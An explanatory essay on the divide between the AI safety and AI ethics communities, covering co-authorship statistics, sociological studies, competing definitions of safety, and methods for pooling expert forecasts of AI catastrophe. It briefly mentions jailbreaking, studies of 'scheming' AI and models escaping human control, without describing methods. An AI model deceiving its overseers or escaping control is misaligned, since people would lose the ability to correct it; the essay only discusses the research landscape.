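A paper that matched "jailbreaking", "red teaming" and "hate speech" would score 2/3, because the first two are safety terms and the third is an ethics term. Papers that scored 1 counted as purely safety (44.6%), those that scored 0 as purely ethics (45.9%), and the rest as mixed (9.5%). Authors received scores the same way, based on all their papers together. The co-author analysis covered only the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the collection.

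Two people have a tie if they have written a paper together. The main result is the share of ties that join people on the same side:

same-side share = (safety–safety ties + ethics–ethics ties) / all ties

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe work on safety, and each pair of them has written a paper together, which makes three ties. Dev and Elif work on ethics and have written a paper together, and Chloe has written one with Dev. Four of the five ties, or 80%, are between people in the same field. Chloe has the most ties. If she left, only the ties between Ana and Ben and between Dev and Elif would remain, and the share within a field would rise to 100%.

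A high share of same-side co-authorships can result from unequal group sizes rather than a preference for one's own side. If 90% of researchers worked on safety and 10% on ethics, and everyone chose co-authors at random, 81% of ties would join two safety researchers and 1% would join two ethics researchers, for a same-side share of 82%. With two groups of equal size, the share would be 50%.

The share that Roytburg and Miller found was 83.1%. Their two groups are similar in size, and the published figures imply that random choice would have produced about 51%, so group size does not explain the result. They then removed the authors with the most ties:

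| Authors removed | Same-side share of all ties | Safety researchers' ties with their own side | Ethics researchers' ties with their own side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.1% | 73.5% | 68.2% |
| 100 | 85.8% | 74.4% | 75.9% |
| 200 | 89.7% | 80.2% | 82.4% |
| 400 | 90.7% | 83.5% | 82.2% |

Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the AI safety and AI ethics communities depends on a few well-connected individuals. In their analysis, removing 400 people, about 9% of the authors, cut the proportion of ties that crossed the divide from 17% to 9%. Their conclusion is true, but mostly because a few prolific people connect almost any two groups of AI researchers. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest co-authorship chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher, and on 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random.

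The 83.1% figure probably overstates the preference for one's own side, because the method gives co-authors similar scores. Two people who have published only with each other receive the same score, whatever their other interests. Randomly shuffling the labels does not correct for this, because it breaks the connection between a paper's topic and its authors' labels.

The figure also includes people who aren't specialists, although Roytburg and Miller's wording suggests otherwise. Of the authors they analysed, 51% had mixed scores. A purely safety author and a purely ethics author could not have written a paper together, because it would have to contain only safety terms and also only ethics terms. Every co-authorship across the divide must therefore involve someone with a mixed score. The published percentages fit a count that assigned each mixed author to one side, but Roytburg and Miller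 do not explain how they did this.

Another of their results suggests that the two groups are not closed to each other. Chains of at most five ties connected 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers, 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each side, and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. If the labels had been assigned at random, 21.5% of the mixed pairs would have been connected, so the two sides are somewhat separate. But on average, ethics researchers were connected to a slightly larger share of safety researchers than of other ethics researchers. Safety researchers appear to form a much denser network than ethics researchers do.

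The study also defines "safety" broadly. Its list of safety terms includes "interpretability", "testing" and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), so many of the safety authors may never have worried about extinction. The collection does not include forum posts, where much of the argument about extinction takes place. The study is therefore better evidence of how computer scientists divide up their work than of the dispute between people who fear a catastrophe and people who think the fear is a distraction.

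### Sociological accounts of AI safety

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future have merged into one community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They describe a typical path in which a student joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job at an AI company and reads safety papers in the evenings. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried promised the community a lot of money through his FTX Future Fund. The fund closed when his company went bankrupt later that year, but the community continued to grow.

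According to a summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues found that the AI safety community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that its close ties and shared jargon create a risk that everyone will think alike. Transformer reports that researchers must earn the trust of existing members to join the AI Alignment Forum, and that working on the subject professionally is not enough. It also cites Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research team and said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger.

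Transformer quotes critics within the field who compare studies of "scheming" AI systems with the ape-language research of 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into their behaviour. A small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the papers on scheming, and many of them already expected superhuman AI soon. The critics take the risk of scheming seriously and want better experiments.

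Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left AI ethics out of their study, so their evidence can show that the safety community is close-knit, but not that it is more close-knit than the ethics community. The loose ethics network in Roytburg and Miller's data suggests that it may be, at least among people who publish at conferences. A close-knit community can still be right, as the Edinburgh anatomists were about phrenology.

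Thieser, LaViolette and Eyal (2026) studied technical experiments, co-authorship and job advertisements for *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, and they describe the same people as standing between fields rather than forming a new one. Researchers with both academic and industrial credentials connected universities to AI companies. The experiments made speculative dangers concrete by producing small versions of them in a laboratory. According to Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025), the 168 advertisements often asked for contradictory qualities, such as academic rigour with industry innovation, or independence with teamwork. The work itself contains a similar tension, since the methods that make AI safer can also make it more capable.

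Thieser and colleagues think this vagueness is useful because it lets universities, companies, charities and governments all take part in AI safety without first agreeing on what it is. This is compatible with what Ahmed and colleagues found, because people at very different institutions can still read the same forums. But the advertisements came from the website of 80,000 Hours, a careers service that grew out of effective altruism, so they may not represent safety jobs elsewhere.

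A third account, Zilberstein's *Jurisdictional Gerrymandering* (2026), is a study of people who develop AI for healthcare and accept that technology cannot solve health inequality. They treated defining the problem and solving it as separate jobs, and asserted or gave up authority over each as it suited them, without claiming to have a solution or leaving the problem to others. Developers of a program that predicts which patients need extra care might, for example, criticise biased medical records, say that hospitals must deal with unequal access, and still present fairness as a reason to fund the program. This lets experts keep influence over a problem without being held responsible for the results. Zilberstein calls it jurisdictional gerrymandering, after the practice of redrawing electoral boundaries for advantage.

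Harvard GSAS describes two of the laboratories Zilberstein visited. One had plenty of computing power but no senior doctors to judge whether its tools were useful. The other worked closely with doctors but could not afford the computing power it needed, because the hospital had a tight budget and its leaders doubted the value of AI. A team in such conditions can care about a problem and still be unable to solve it.

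The idea could apply to both sides of the dispute between ethics and safety, although Zilberstein's evidence does not concern that dispute. An AI company might warn that its technology could cause a catastrophe, say that only governments can prevent one, and present its own caution as a reason to let the company continue. An ethics researcher might argue that no technical change can fix an unjust institution and still expect a role in every decision about the technology. It is not known whether either pattern is common.

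### Two meanings of "safe"

Governments have to decide whose description of the problem to write into policy. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents that both call for safe AI, but in different senses. The White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022 as non-binding guidance. Its first principle, "Safe and Effective Systems", covers discrimination and other harms a system might cause in normal use, and calls for independent audits. California's bill SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, addressed mass casualties and very large financial losses, and would have applied only to the most expensive models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month.

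A system could be safe in one sense and not in the other. A small program that wrongly refuses benefits to disabled applicants would fail the blueprint's test, but SB 1047 would not have applied to it. A large model might do well in an audit for discrimination because it treats every group of users equally, and still give a terrorist useful advice about a weapon.

In Abbott's terms, this is a contest over jurisdiction, the recognised right to define and handle a problem. The blueprint's meaning favours statisticians who can measure bias, lawyers who know discrimination law and social scientists who study how offices use software, while SB 1047's favours people who can test whether a model would help with a cyberattack or escape control. Both groups could continue their research whichever meaning was adopted, but the group it favoured would get more of the paid testing work and more influence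 over the rules.

Abbott expected such contests to take place at work, in public opinion and in law, and this one has reached all three. Companies already hire people to test models for bias and for dangerous abilities. The public argument was especially visible at the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, where much of the discussion concerned extinction. Vice President Kamala Harris asked of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, "is that not existential for her?" She was using the safety community's word, "existential", to widen the list of harms, and so the list of relevant experts. Neither side won in law, since the blueprint was not binding and SB 1047 never took effect.

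Abbott's theory assumes that each side resembles a profession, and it fits poorly here. Wang traces the blueprint's meaning of safety to conventional safety science, which aims to keep the risks of normal operation below an acceptable level. The concern with extinction has roots in early cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Wang cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that capable machines might come to dominate people. The blueprint, which was closer to the ethics community, thus used an engineering idea of safety, while the bill, which was closer to the safety community, used a more speculative one. This is probably the opposite of what someone would have guessed from the disciplines behind each document.

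Wang calls safety a boundary object, an idea loose enough for different groups to share without agreeing on its meaning. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI applied the word to civil rights, jobs and biological weapons. This let people with different concerns support one policy, but Wang warns that vagueness can also hide real choices. If officials justify restrictions on computer chips as safety measures, they may avoid a debate about whether rivalry with China makes the world safer.

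### Whether "AI safety" already includes ethics

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the usual definition of AI safety covers much of AI ethics. Many safety researchers and organisations define their field as the attempt to prevent or reduce harm from AI. By that definition, research on bias, privacy and misinformation is safety research. In practice, people in the field often use the term more narrowly. Some reserve it for catastrophes that future systems might cause, and others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. The engineering definition would exclude some of the field's best-known work, such as the argument for instrumental convergence.

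Harding and Kirk-Giannini, both philosophers, want researchers to apply the broad definition consistently. This definition explains why topics as different as power-seeking and the detection of unusual inputs belong to one field. They also expect it to reduce harm, because funders and officials would judge each project by how much harm it could prevent rather than by which community it came from. Researchers who study social harms would then have a place in political discussions of AI safety.

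Even the broad definition leaves out some ethics research. For example, people could question a government's right to watch them even if its surveillance system were accurate and injured nobody. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that questions about power, legitimacy and justice for people already harmed are mostly not about harm reduction. These questions are central to AI ethics, so ethics researchers could reasonably refuse to become a branch of AI safety. They would also be joining a community with its own donors, forums and training programmes, and a new definition would not give them control of any of these.

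Some critics would rather talk about accountability than safety. In *Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI*, Maeda and Buening (2026) discuss chatbots that behave like people and can harm users through the relationships they form. Maeda and Buening object that talk of safety makes such harm look like a malfunction or the user's mistake, which a company can fix with a technical adjustment or a warning. Talk of accountability, they argue, directs attention to the structures behind the harm and to external regulation.

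### Four ways of handling the tension

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways the AI ethics and AI safety communities deal with each other. In radical confrontation, people mainly try to discredit the other side, for example by accusing its founders of bad intentions or dismissing the problems it studies as trivial. Others disengage, saying they would rather get on with the technical work. In compartmentalised coexistence, the two sides attend the same conference but speak in separate sessions, each politely mentioning the other's concerns. Critical bridging, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour, means stating the disagreements openly and working together on shared problems.

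In their collection of papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found several problems that concern both fields, including misleading benchmarks, unexplained decisions, weak regulation and the malicious use of AI. A benchmark that exaggerates what a model can do, for example, is a problem for researchers studying either fairness or loss of control. The abstracts of safety papers have also become more similar to those of ethics papers. This could mean that safety researchers are taking up ethics topics, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that AI writing tools may be making everyone's prose more alike.

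The four kinds classify behaviour, and nobody has counted how common each is or tested which works best. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that they may underestimate the value of confrontation. If a company adopts the language of both communities but changes nothing, a critic who refuses to cooperate may do more good than one who joins its advisory board.

Cooperation has been difficult even where people want it. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds a conference meant to unite the two sides. One researcher told Bo and colleagues that attempts to do so at the 2026 meeting "didn't quite work this year", and another said the safety groups had the "money and presence".

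### Discipline compared with values, money and networks

The split does not follow disciplines, because computer scientists are not mostly on one side. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,959 purely ethics papers, but only 1,349 papers of any kind in their collection came from FAccT and AIES. More than half of the purely ethics papers must therefore have appeared at general conferences on machine learning or language processing, where safety researchers also publish. The founders of AI safety included a philosopher and a writer with no university training in the subject.

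Bo and colleagues tested the influence of discipline more directly. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Of the survey respondents, 32 worked mainly on technical research, 26 on sociotechnical research (the study of AI together with the people and institutions around it), 25 on governance and 10 on moral and philosophical questions. The respondents rated four possible harms, including the erosion of human skills, biased decisions and human extinction. The groups largely agreed on how serious each risk was. The only difference was that governance researchers considered the harms more imminent.

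The researchers disagreed more about methods. For serious and current risks, sociotechnical researchers rated research with human participants 0.74 points more useful than alternatives such as automated tests, while technical researchers rated it about 0.42 points more useful. Technical researchers also collaborated least with people in other areas. Training seems to matter, since some technical researchers knew little about qualitative methods and one thought qualitative results might be easier to manipulate.

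But the interviews also suggest that incentives shape what researchers study. One researcher estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had to abandon a $300,000 experiment with human participants after losing a grant. A doctoral student hid social questions inside a conventional AI project because the supervisor cared only about benchmark scores. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she feared that colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research". A survey that recorded only these people's fields and methods would make their choices look like the result of training.

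The agreement about risks deserves some caution because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from the conference that tries to unite the two communities, and 77 of the 93 respondents said they worked in more than one area. People who refuse to talk to the other side were unlikely to be there. The safety researchers in Field's survey were much more worried about catastrophe than other AI researchers, but only about seven safety researchers took part. Together, the two surveys suggest that discipline affects how people study AI's harms more than which harms they fear, but neither sample is good enough to settle the matter.

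Money and networks are more promising explanations for which community a researcher joins. A computer science student who goes through a safety programme and posts on its forums will meet different problems and donors from one who attends FAccT. According to Transformer, many prominent safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including his *Harry Potter* fan fiction, with influencing their decision to join the field. If so, their interest came at least partly from outside their formal education. None of these studies compares individual researchers' funding or acquaintances with their opinions. Donors may change what researchers believe, or they may choose researchers who already agree with them.

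Values are even harder to separate from the other influences. Two computer scientists with the same training who agreed on every probability would still choose different problems if one was concerned for future generations and the other for people who suffer injustice now. Yet these commitments may also grow after someone joins a community, because colleagues share them and the work gives them a purpose. Ahmed and colleagues describe a culture that fuses moral convictions with factual claims. If that is right, the question of whether values or networks came first may have no general answer, since people can acquire both at once, for example in a reading group.

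## Combining two expert camps' forecasts into one probability

In *Roots of Disagreement*, the final median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the worried experts and 0.12% among the sceptical ones. An official could combine these figures with a pooling rule, a formula that turns several experts' probabilities into one. Common pooling rules give results from about 10% to below 0.12%, so the choice of rule matters far more than anything the groups learned from eight weeks of argument.

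### Two ways of averaging

The arithmetic mean is half the sum of the two probabilities:

(20% + 0.12%) / 2 = 10.06%

The geometric mean of odds uses ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. One multiplies the two camps' odds, takes the square root and turns the result back into a probability:

odds for 20% = 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25

odds for 0.12% = 0.0012 / 0.9988 ≈ 0.0012

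pooled odds = √(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173

pooled probability = 0.0173 / 1.0173 ≈ 1.7%

Odds are necessary because the geometric means of the probabilities do not add up to 100%. The geometric mean of the two catastrophe probabilities, 20% and 0.12%, is 1.5%. The geometric mean of the corresponding probabilities of no catastrophe, 80% and 99.88%, is 89.4%, so the two means total about 91%.

| One camp | The other camp | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
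|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 40% | 0.12% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 0.012% | 10.0% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 3.2% |

The pair in the last row comes from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay in favour of the arithmetic mean. The two rules give fairly similar results when experts differ by a factor of ten, but very different results when they differ by a factor of 167. The arithmetic mean then depends almost entirely on the higher estimate, so it would barely change if the sceptics divided their estimate by ten. The geometric mean responds to both camps, but a single estimate of exactly zero makes it zero regardless of the other estimates, and seven people in the 2022 tournament gave that answer.

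The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one camp has the right picture and nobody can tell which. There is then a 50% chance that the risk is 20% and a 50% chance that it is 0.12%, so the overall risk is 10.06%. By the same reasoning, someone who is 90% sure that the sceptics are right should still put the risk at 2.1%, and would have to be 92% sure to get down to 1.7%. On this view, using the geometric mean amounts to siding with the sceptics without giving a reason.

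The geometric mean of odds is easier to defend if both camps are imperfect judges of the same evidence, and each is as likely to overstate the odds by a given factor as to understate them by that factor. Their errors then tend to cancel. On past forecasts with known outcomes, this method has tended to be somewhat more accurate than the arithmetic mean, though few of those forecasts were about events as unusual as extinction.

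The geometric mean also gives the same result whether the official pools the estimates before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose researchers get a test result that is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each camp should multiply its odds by four, which raises the estimates to 50% and 0.48%. The geometric mean then rises to 6.5% in either order. With the arithmetic mean, pooling the new estimates gives 25%, while updating the old pooled figure gives 31%. A defender of the arithmetic mean can reply that the official should also have changed the weights. The worried camp had thought the test result more likely than the sceptics had, so the result is evidence for the worried camp's view. Shifting the right amount of weight towards that camp gives 31% in either order.

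The case for the arithmetic mean is stronger for the two groups in *Roots of Disagreement* than for most panels, because they had different general outlooks and had already shared their evidence. But that case also requires one of the groups to be right, and both could be wrong. Writers on AI risk have not settled which mean to use. *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay that put the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, relied on the geometric mean. A reader replied that the essay greatly exaggerated how confident anyone should be in that choice. Its author agreed that there was a reasonable argument for arithmetic means, but still considered the geometric mean of odds a sound default.

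### The median and the guest list

Many surveys report the median, the middle answer when all answers are ranked. One extreme answer usually cannot move it far, but it depends heavily on who took part. *Roots of Disagreement* had 11 people on each side. If everyone had given their own side's median, the median of all 22 answers would have been about 10%, halfway between the worried side's 20% and the sceptics' 0.12%. Adding one more worried participant would have raised it to 20%, and adding one more sceptic instead would have lowered it to 0.12%.

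Real answers vary within each camp, so the change is usually less abrupt. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give the spread of the extinction estimates in the 2022 tournament. A quarter of the AI experts answered 0.25% or less, half answered 3% or less, and a quarter answered at least 12%. Three quarters of the superforecasters answered 1% or less. A panel with equal numbers of both would therefore have had a median of at most 1%, a third of the AI experts' own median. The organisers of a panel could get either figure just by choosing whom to include.

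### Extremizing

Extremizing means moving a pooled probability further from 50%. The justification is that people with different evidence should be more confident together than any of them is alone. Suppose a patient has an even chance of having a disease, and two doctors each see a separate test result that is four times as likely if the patient has it. Each doctor says 80%. Together the results make the odds 16 to 1, or 94%, but any average of 80% and 80% is 80%. Squaring the pooled odds gives the right answer. If both doctors had seen the same test result, 80% would already be right. Forecasters who extremize usually raise the odds to a power between 1 and 2.

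This procedure can push the two camps' combined forecast below even the sceptics' own estimate. Raising the pooled odds of 0.0173 to the power of 1.5 gives 0.23%, and squaring them gives 0.03%, a quarter of the sceptics' estimate. This happens because the formula assumes that the chance of catastrophe would be 50% if nobody had any evidence. Both camps' estimates are below 50%, so the formula treats both camps as having evidence against a catastrophe.

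For two people with completely separate evidence, the general formula is:

pooled odds = (first person's odds × second person's odds) / starting odds

If the starting probability is 1%, the worried camp's 20% counts as evidence for a catastrophe, the sceptics' 0.12% counts as evidence against it, and the combined forecast is 2.9%. If the starting probability is 0.12%, the sceptics' estimate matches it and adds no evidence, so the combined forecast is 20%. Extremizing can work well on questions with an obvious starting point, such as how often a country's government has lost an election. The two camps disagree about the starting point, so extremizing their estimates mainly reflects what the person doing the calculation assumed.

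### Weighting experts by their accuracy

None of these rules accounts for how good each expert is. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that does. Besides the question of interest, experts answer test questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, such as the volume of a volcanic eruption, an expert gives a middle estimate, a low figure they think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high figure they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

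These three figures divide the possible values into four ranges. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the true values should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Cooke's measure of the mismatch is:

T = 2N × sum over the four ranges of s × ln(s / p)

Here N is the number of test questions, s is the share of true values that fell into a range, and p is the share that should have. The expert's accuracy score is the probability that someone with perfect judgment of uncertainty would, by chance, have a mismatch between s and p at least this large. Suppose two experts each answer 20 test questions. The true values fall into the first expert's four ranges 2, 8, 8 and 2 times, for a score of about 0.62. The second expert is overconfident and gives ranges so narrow that 5 true values fall into each of the four, for a score of about 0.0001. The method also rewards informative answers,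 because anyone could avoid surprises by giving very wide ranges. If these two experts' answers are about equally informative, almost all the weight goes to the first.

*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) reports results for 49 panels. Combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights produced a forecast whose middle was wrong by an average of 3.8 times the true value. Weighting the experts by performance reduced this to 2.2. Simply averaging the experts' middle estimates produced an average error of more than 1,400 times the true value, because a few experts were wrong by many orders of magnitude. In a set of 40 larger panels, having more experts did not reduce the error. Cooke concludes that people who want better forecasts should look for better experts instead of adding more.

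That is good evidence that weighting can help, but how much it helps is uncertain. Cooke shows that rare, enormous errors keep experts' average error from stabilizing, even over 10,000 forecasts. The difference between 3.8 and 2.2 could therefore depend on a few questions. Cooke is also assessing a method he invented.

The method needs test questions that resemble the real one. A volcanologist can answer questions about earlier eruptions, but no AI system has ever caused or nearly caused human extinction. If short-term forecasts were used instead, the choice of questions would largely determine which camp got more weight. In the 2022 tournament, questions about AI progress would have favoured the experts, and questions about climate technology would have favoured the superforecasters. Neither kind of question is known to measure skill at forecasting extinction. Since short-term accuracy was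 almost unrelated to estimates of long-term risk, a fair mixture of questions would probably have left the weights close to equal.

### How many independent opinions a panel contains

Experts who trained together, read the same papers and use the same methods are likely to make the same mistakes, so choosing between two sides by counting the experts on each can mislead. If 40 experts are worried and 10 are not, the worried side doesn't necessarily have four times as much evidence behind it.

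Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much this matters. Suppose n experts make estimates whose errors all have the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r. To find the variance of their average, one adds n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ², then divides by n²:

variance of the average = (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

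The average of m fully independent experts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the panel is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Experts on the panel | Worth at r = 0.1 | Worth at r = 0.3 | Worth at r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 9.8 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If the errors of 50 experts have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, the group is equivalent to about 3.2 independent experts, and adding more experts can't raise that above about 3.3. If the 50 are instead split into two camps of 25, with the same correlation within each camp but independent errors between camps, each camp is equivalent to 3.05 independent experts and the two together to 6.1.

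The same formula can correct the weights for camps of 40 and 10 experts. The larger camp is equivalent to 3.1 independent experts and the smaller one to 2.7, so the larger camp should get about 54% of the weight instead of the 80% it would get by head count. If the larger camp's forecast is 20% and the smaller camp's is 0.12%, the weighted arithmetic mean is 16% by head count and 10.8% with the corrected weights.

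*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites correlations between experts' judgments of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. But the formula uses correlations between experts' errors, and two good forecasters will give similar answers because both are close to the truth. Cooke came closer to measuring correlated errors by comparing where the true values fell within different experts' ranges, and found an average correlation of 0.39. At that level, a typical panel of 11 would be worth little more than two independent experts.

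Nobody has established how correlated AI experts' errors are, so 0.3 is only an illustration. Nobody can measure this for extinction forecasts, because the errors are unknown. Researchers could measure it for short-term forecasts, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel should eventually have enough known outcomes to do so, but the result might not apply to extinction.

It is also uncertain whether camps from different disciplines are independent. *Combining Forecasts* (2020), a guide for forecasters, recommends combining forecasts that use different data or methods, but warns that their errors are nearly always positively correlated. Broomell and Budescu's mathematical model helps explain why. In the model, each expert's judgment is a weighted average of several pieces of evidence plus some random error. Suppose two experts rely on the same two pieces of evidence. One gives the first piece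 twice as much weight as the second, and the other does the reverse. If the two pieces are unrelated and there is no random error, the experts' judgments will have a correlation of 0.8 over many cases. If the two pieces usually point the same way, the correlation will be higher. Training that changes only how people weigh shared evidence may therefore leave their judgments very similar.

Economists and machine-learning experts made nearly identical forecasts for METR's 2025 trial, which may be a real example of correlated errors between camps. With 25 experts in each camp, a correlation of just 0.1 between the two camps' errors would make the combined panel equivalent to 4.7 independent experts, down from 6.1 with no such correlation. To make the forecasts more independent, an organiser would have to look for people with different evidence, which different degrees do not guarantee.

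### Whose opinion should count

All these calculations start after somebody has decided who the experts are. In *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman likens a novice who must choose between two experts to a juror who hears two conflicting witnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman asks whether a novice can check intellectual experts in a similar way.

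Goldman defines experts by their knowledge rather than their reputation. They hold more true beliefs about their subject, or fewer false ones, than the great majority of people, and they can use what they know to answer new questions. They must also know a substantial body of truths about the subject, so if nearly everybody is badly mistaken about it, someone who only avoids a few of the common mistakes is not an expert. By this standard, there may be no experts on human extinction caused by AI. Machine-learning researchers know a great deal about training models, and superforecasters know how to handle uncertainty, but nobody has shown that either group knows much about how a conflict between people and a more capable AI would end.

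The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* suggests five questions for policymakers in the novice's position, and Goldman considers much the same kinds of evidence. Each question is harder to answer for AI extinction than it would be for most subjects:

- **Do the arguments make sense?** An official can follow the argument for instrumental convergence and the reply that people will keep control. But so could both groups in *Roots of Disagreement*, and they still disagreed.
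- **Who is more credible?** Even Turing Award winners disagree, and their prize was not for predicting how societies respond to AI.
- **Which side has the numbers?** Head counts mean little unless the official knows how independent the experts are.
- **Who has interests or biases?** Both sides have employers, funders and reputations, and an interest does not reveal how far an estimate is wrong.
- **Who has the better record?** The available records concern much more ordinary events.

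An official can still use these checks to discount a commentator who cannot explain the opposing argument or has never made a forecast specific enough to check. The checks do not help the official choose between careful people who say 20% and careful people who say 0.12%.

Another philosopher, Nathan Ballantyne, studied experts who make judgments outside their field. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) opens with Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the treatment and did not find the effects he claimed. Ballantyne holds that expertise in a field requires both enough of the relevant evidence and the skills to interpret it, which Pauling lacked in medicine.

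Trespassing is hard to avoid on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which require evidence or skills from more than one field. He gives the example of what killed the dinosaurs, a question for palaeontologists, geologists, climate scientists and oceanographers. AI extinction is an even clearer case. One route to it has four steps, each with a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened:

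P(extinction) = P(AI surpasses people) × P(people lose control of it) × P(it tries to kill everyone or does so as a side effect) × P(nobody stops it)

Machine-learning researchers know most about the first two steps. The third also involves theories of how goals develop, and the fourth depends on biology, weapons, infrastructure and governments. If both camps put the first step at 90%, a camp that gives each of the other three 60% gets a total of about 19%, while a camp that gives each of them 11% gets 0.12%. A five- to sixfold difference at each of those three steps can therefore produce almost the whole gap between the camps. Most people in both camps are outside their own field for at least two of the steps.

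An organiser could use this structure to ask experts in each field only about the step they know. According to *On "Epistemic Trespassing" and Intellectual Modesty*, Ballantyne's account allows experts from several fields to answer a hybridized question together, so no one person has to master them all. But somebody has to choose the steps, and leaving out a route to extinction will make the total too low. The steps also affect each other. For example, a virologist cannot say whether anyone would stop an engineered epidemic without knowing what sort of AI system is behind it.

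Ballantyne wants people who answer hybridized questions alone to be much less confident. This sensible advice doesn't favour either camp. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% is 99.88% sure it won't happen, which sounds like the more confident position. The sceptics could answer that modesty means starting from the fact that no technology has ever wiped out humanity, and that a forecast as high as 20% takes more confidence in a theory than anybody should have.

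Noah Smith, an economist and blogger, objects to the idea of epistemic trespassing. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, he describes Ballantyne's essay as a long argument for staying in one's lane and asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. The question matters for AI because economists who doubt that AI will change the world quickly are trespassers if the subject belongs to machine-learning researchers, while Hinton and LeCun are trespassers if it belongs to people who study societies and institutions. Ballantyne's definition partly answers the question because it depends on evidence and skills rather than job titles, so an economist who learns how language models work can stop trespassing on that part of the subject.

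### The case against using these probabilities in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not use probabilities of human extinction from AI, however anyone combines them. A government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept. If it restricts the release of open AI models because of a 10% risk, it has to be able to explain where the 10% came from, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can.

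Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to estimate the probability of extinction by AI. A forecaster can count similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Examples such as the extinction of animals or the industrial revolution don't show whether people would lose control of a superintelligent machine. A forecaster can also calculate the risk from a theory. This works for asteroids, because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones happen and what they would do. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government. The remaining option is personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point out that the written explanations in the 2022 tournament contained much the same speculation that anybody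 might come up with.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary track records cannot show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks, so a good record cannot make up for a missing explanation of such forecasts the way it normally would. They compare a hypothetical forecaster who knows every event's true probability with one who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first forecaster would need about 100 million forecasts to come out ahead reliably on one common scoring rule, and about a trillion on another.

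Their arithmetic is right, but their conclusion that such exaggeration is undetectable is too strong. The two forecasters differ on only 1% of the events in the example, so the other 99% obscure the difference between them. A test that used only rare events would detect exaggeration much faster. If someone gave each of 500 independent events a 1% chance and none happened, that outcome would have a probability of less than 1% under their own forecasts. In practice, it would be hard to find hundreds of rare events that take the same skill to forecast as human extinction from AI, which leads back to the objection that nothing in the past is similar enough.

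Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that pooling helps. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Averaging reduces errors that differ between people, but not a bias they share. If forced to choose, Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters over the AI experts, because they believe trained forecasters generally do better than specialists. But neither group had a clear overall lead in the tournament's short-term results, which weakens the case for that preference.

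In a reply titled *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, argues that putting probabilities even on events of this kind is useful and can help with policy. A summary of the reply on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that probabilities show who forecasts AI progress accurately, and that they can be used alongside scenarios and verbal descriptions. Probabilities do make forecasters more accountable, because an official can check a forecast of "20% by 2030" more easily than a claim that something "could well happen". But this supports forecasts of AI progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor already accept, more than forecasts of extinction.

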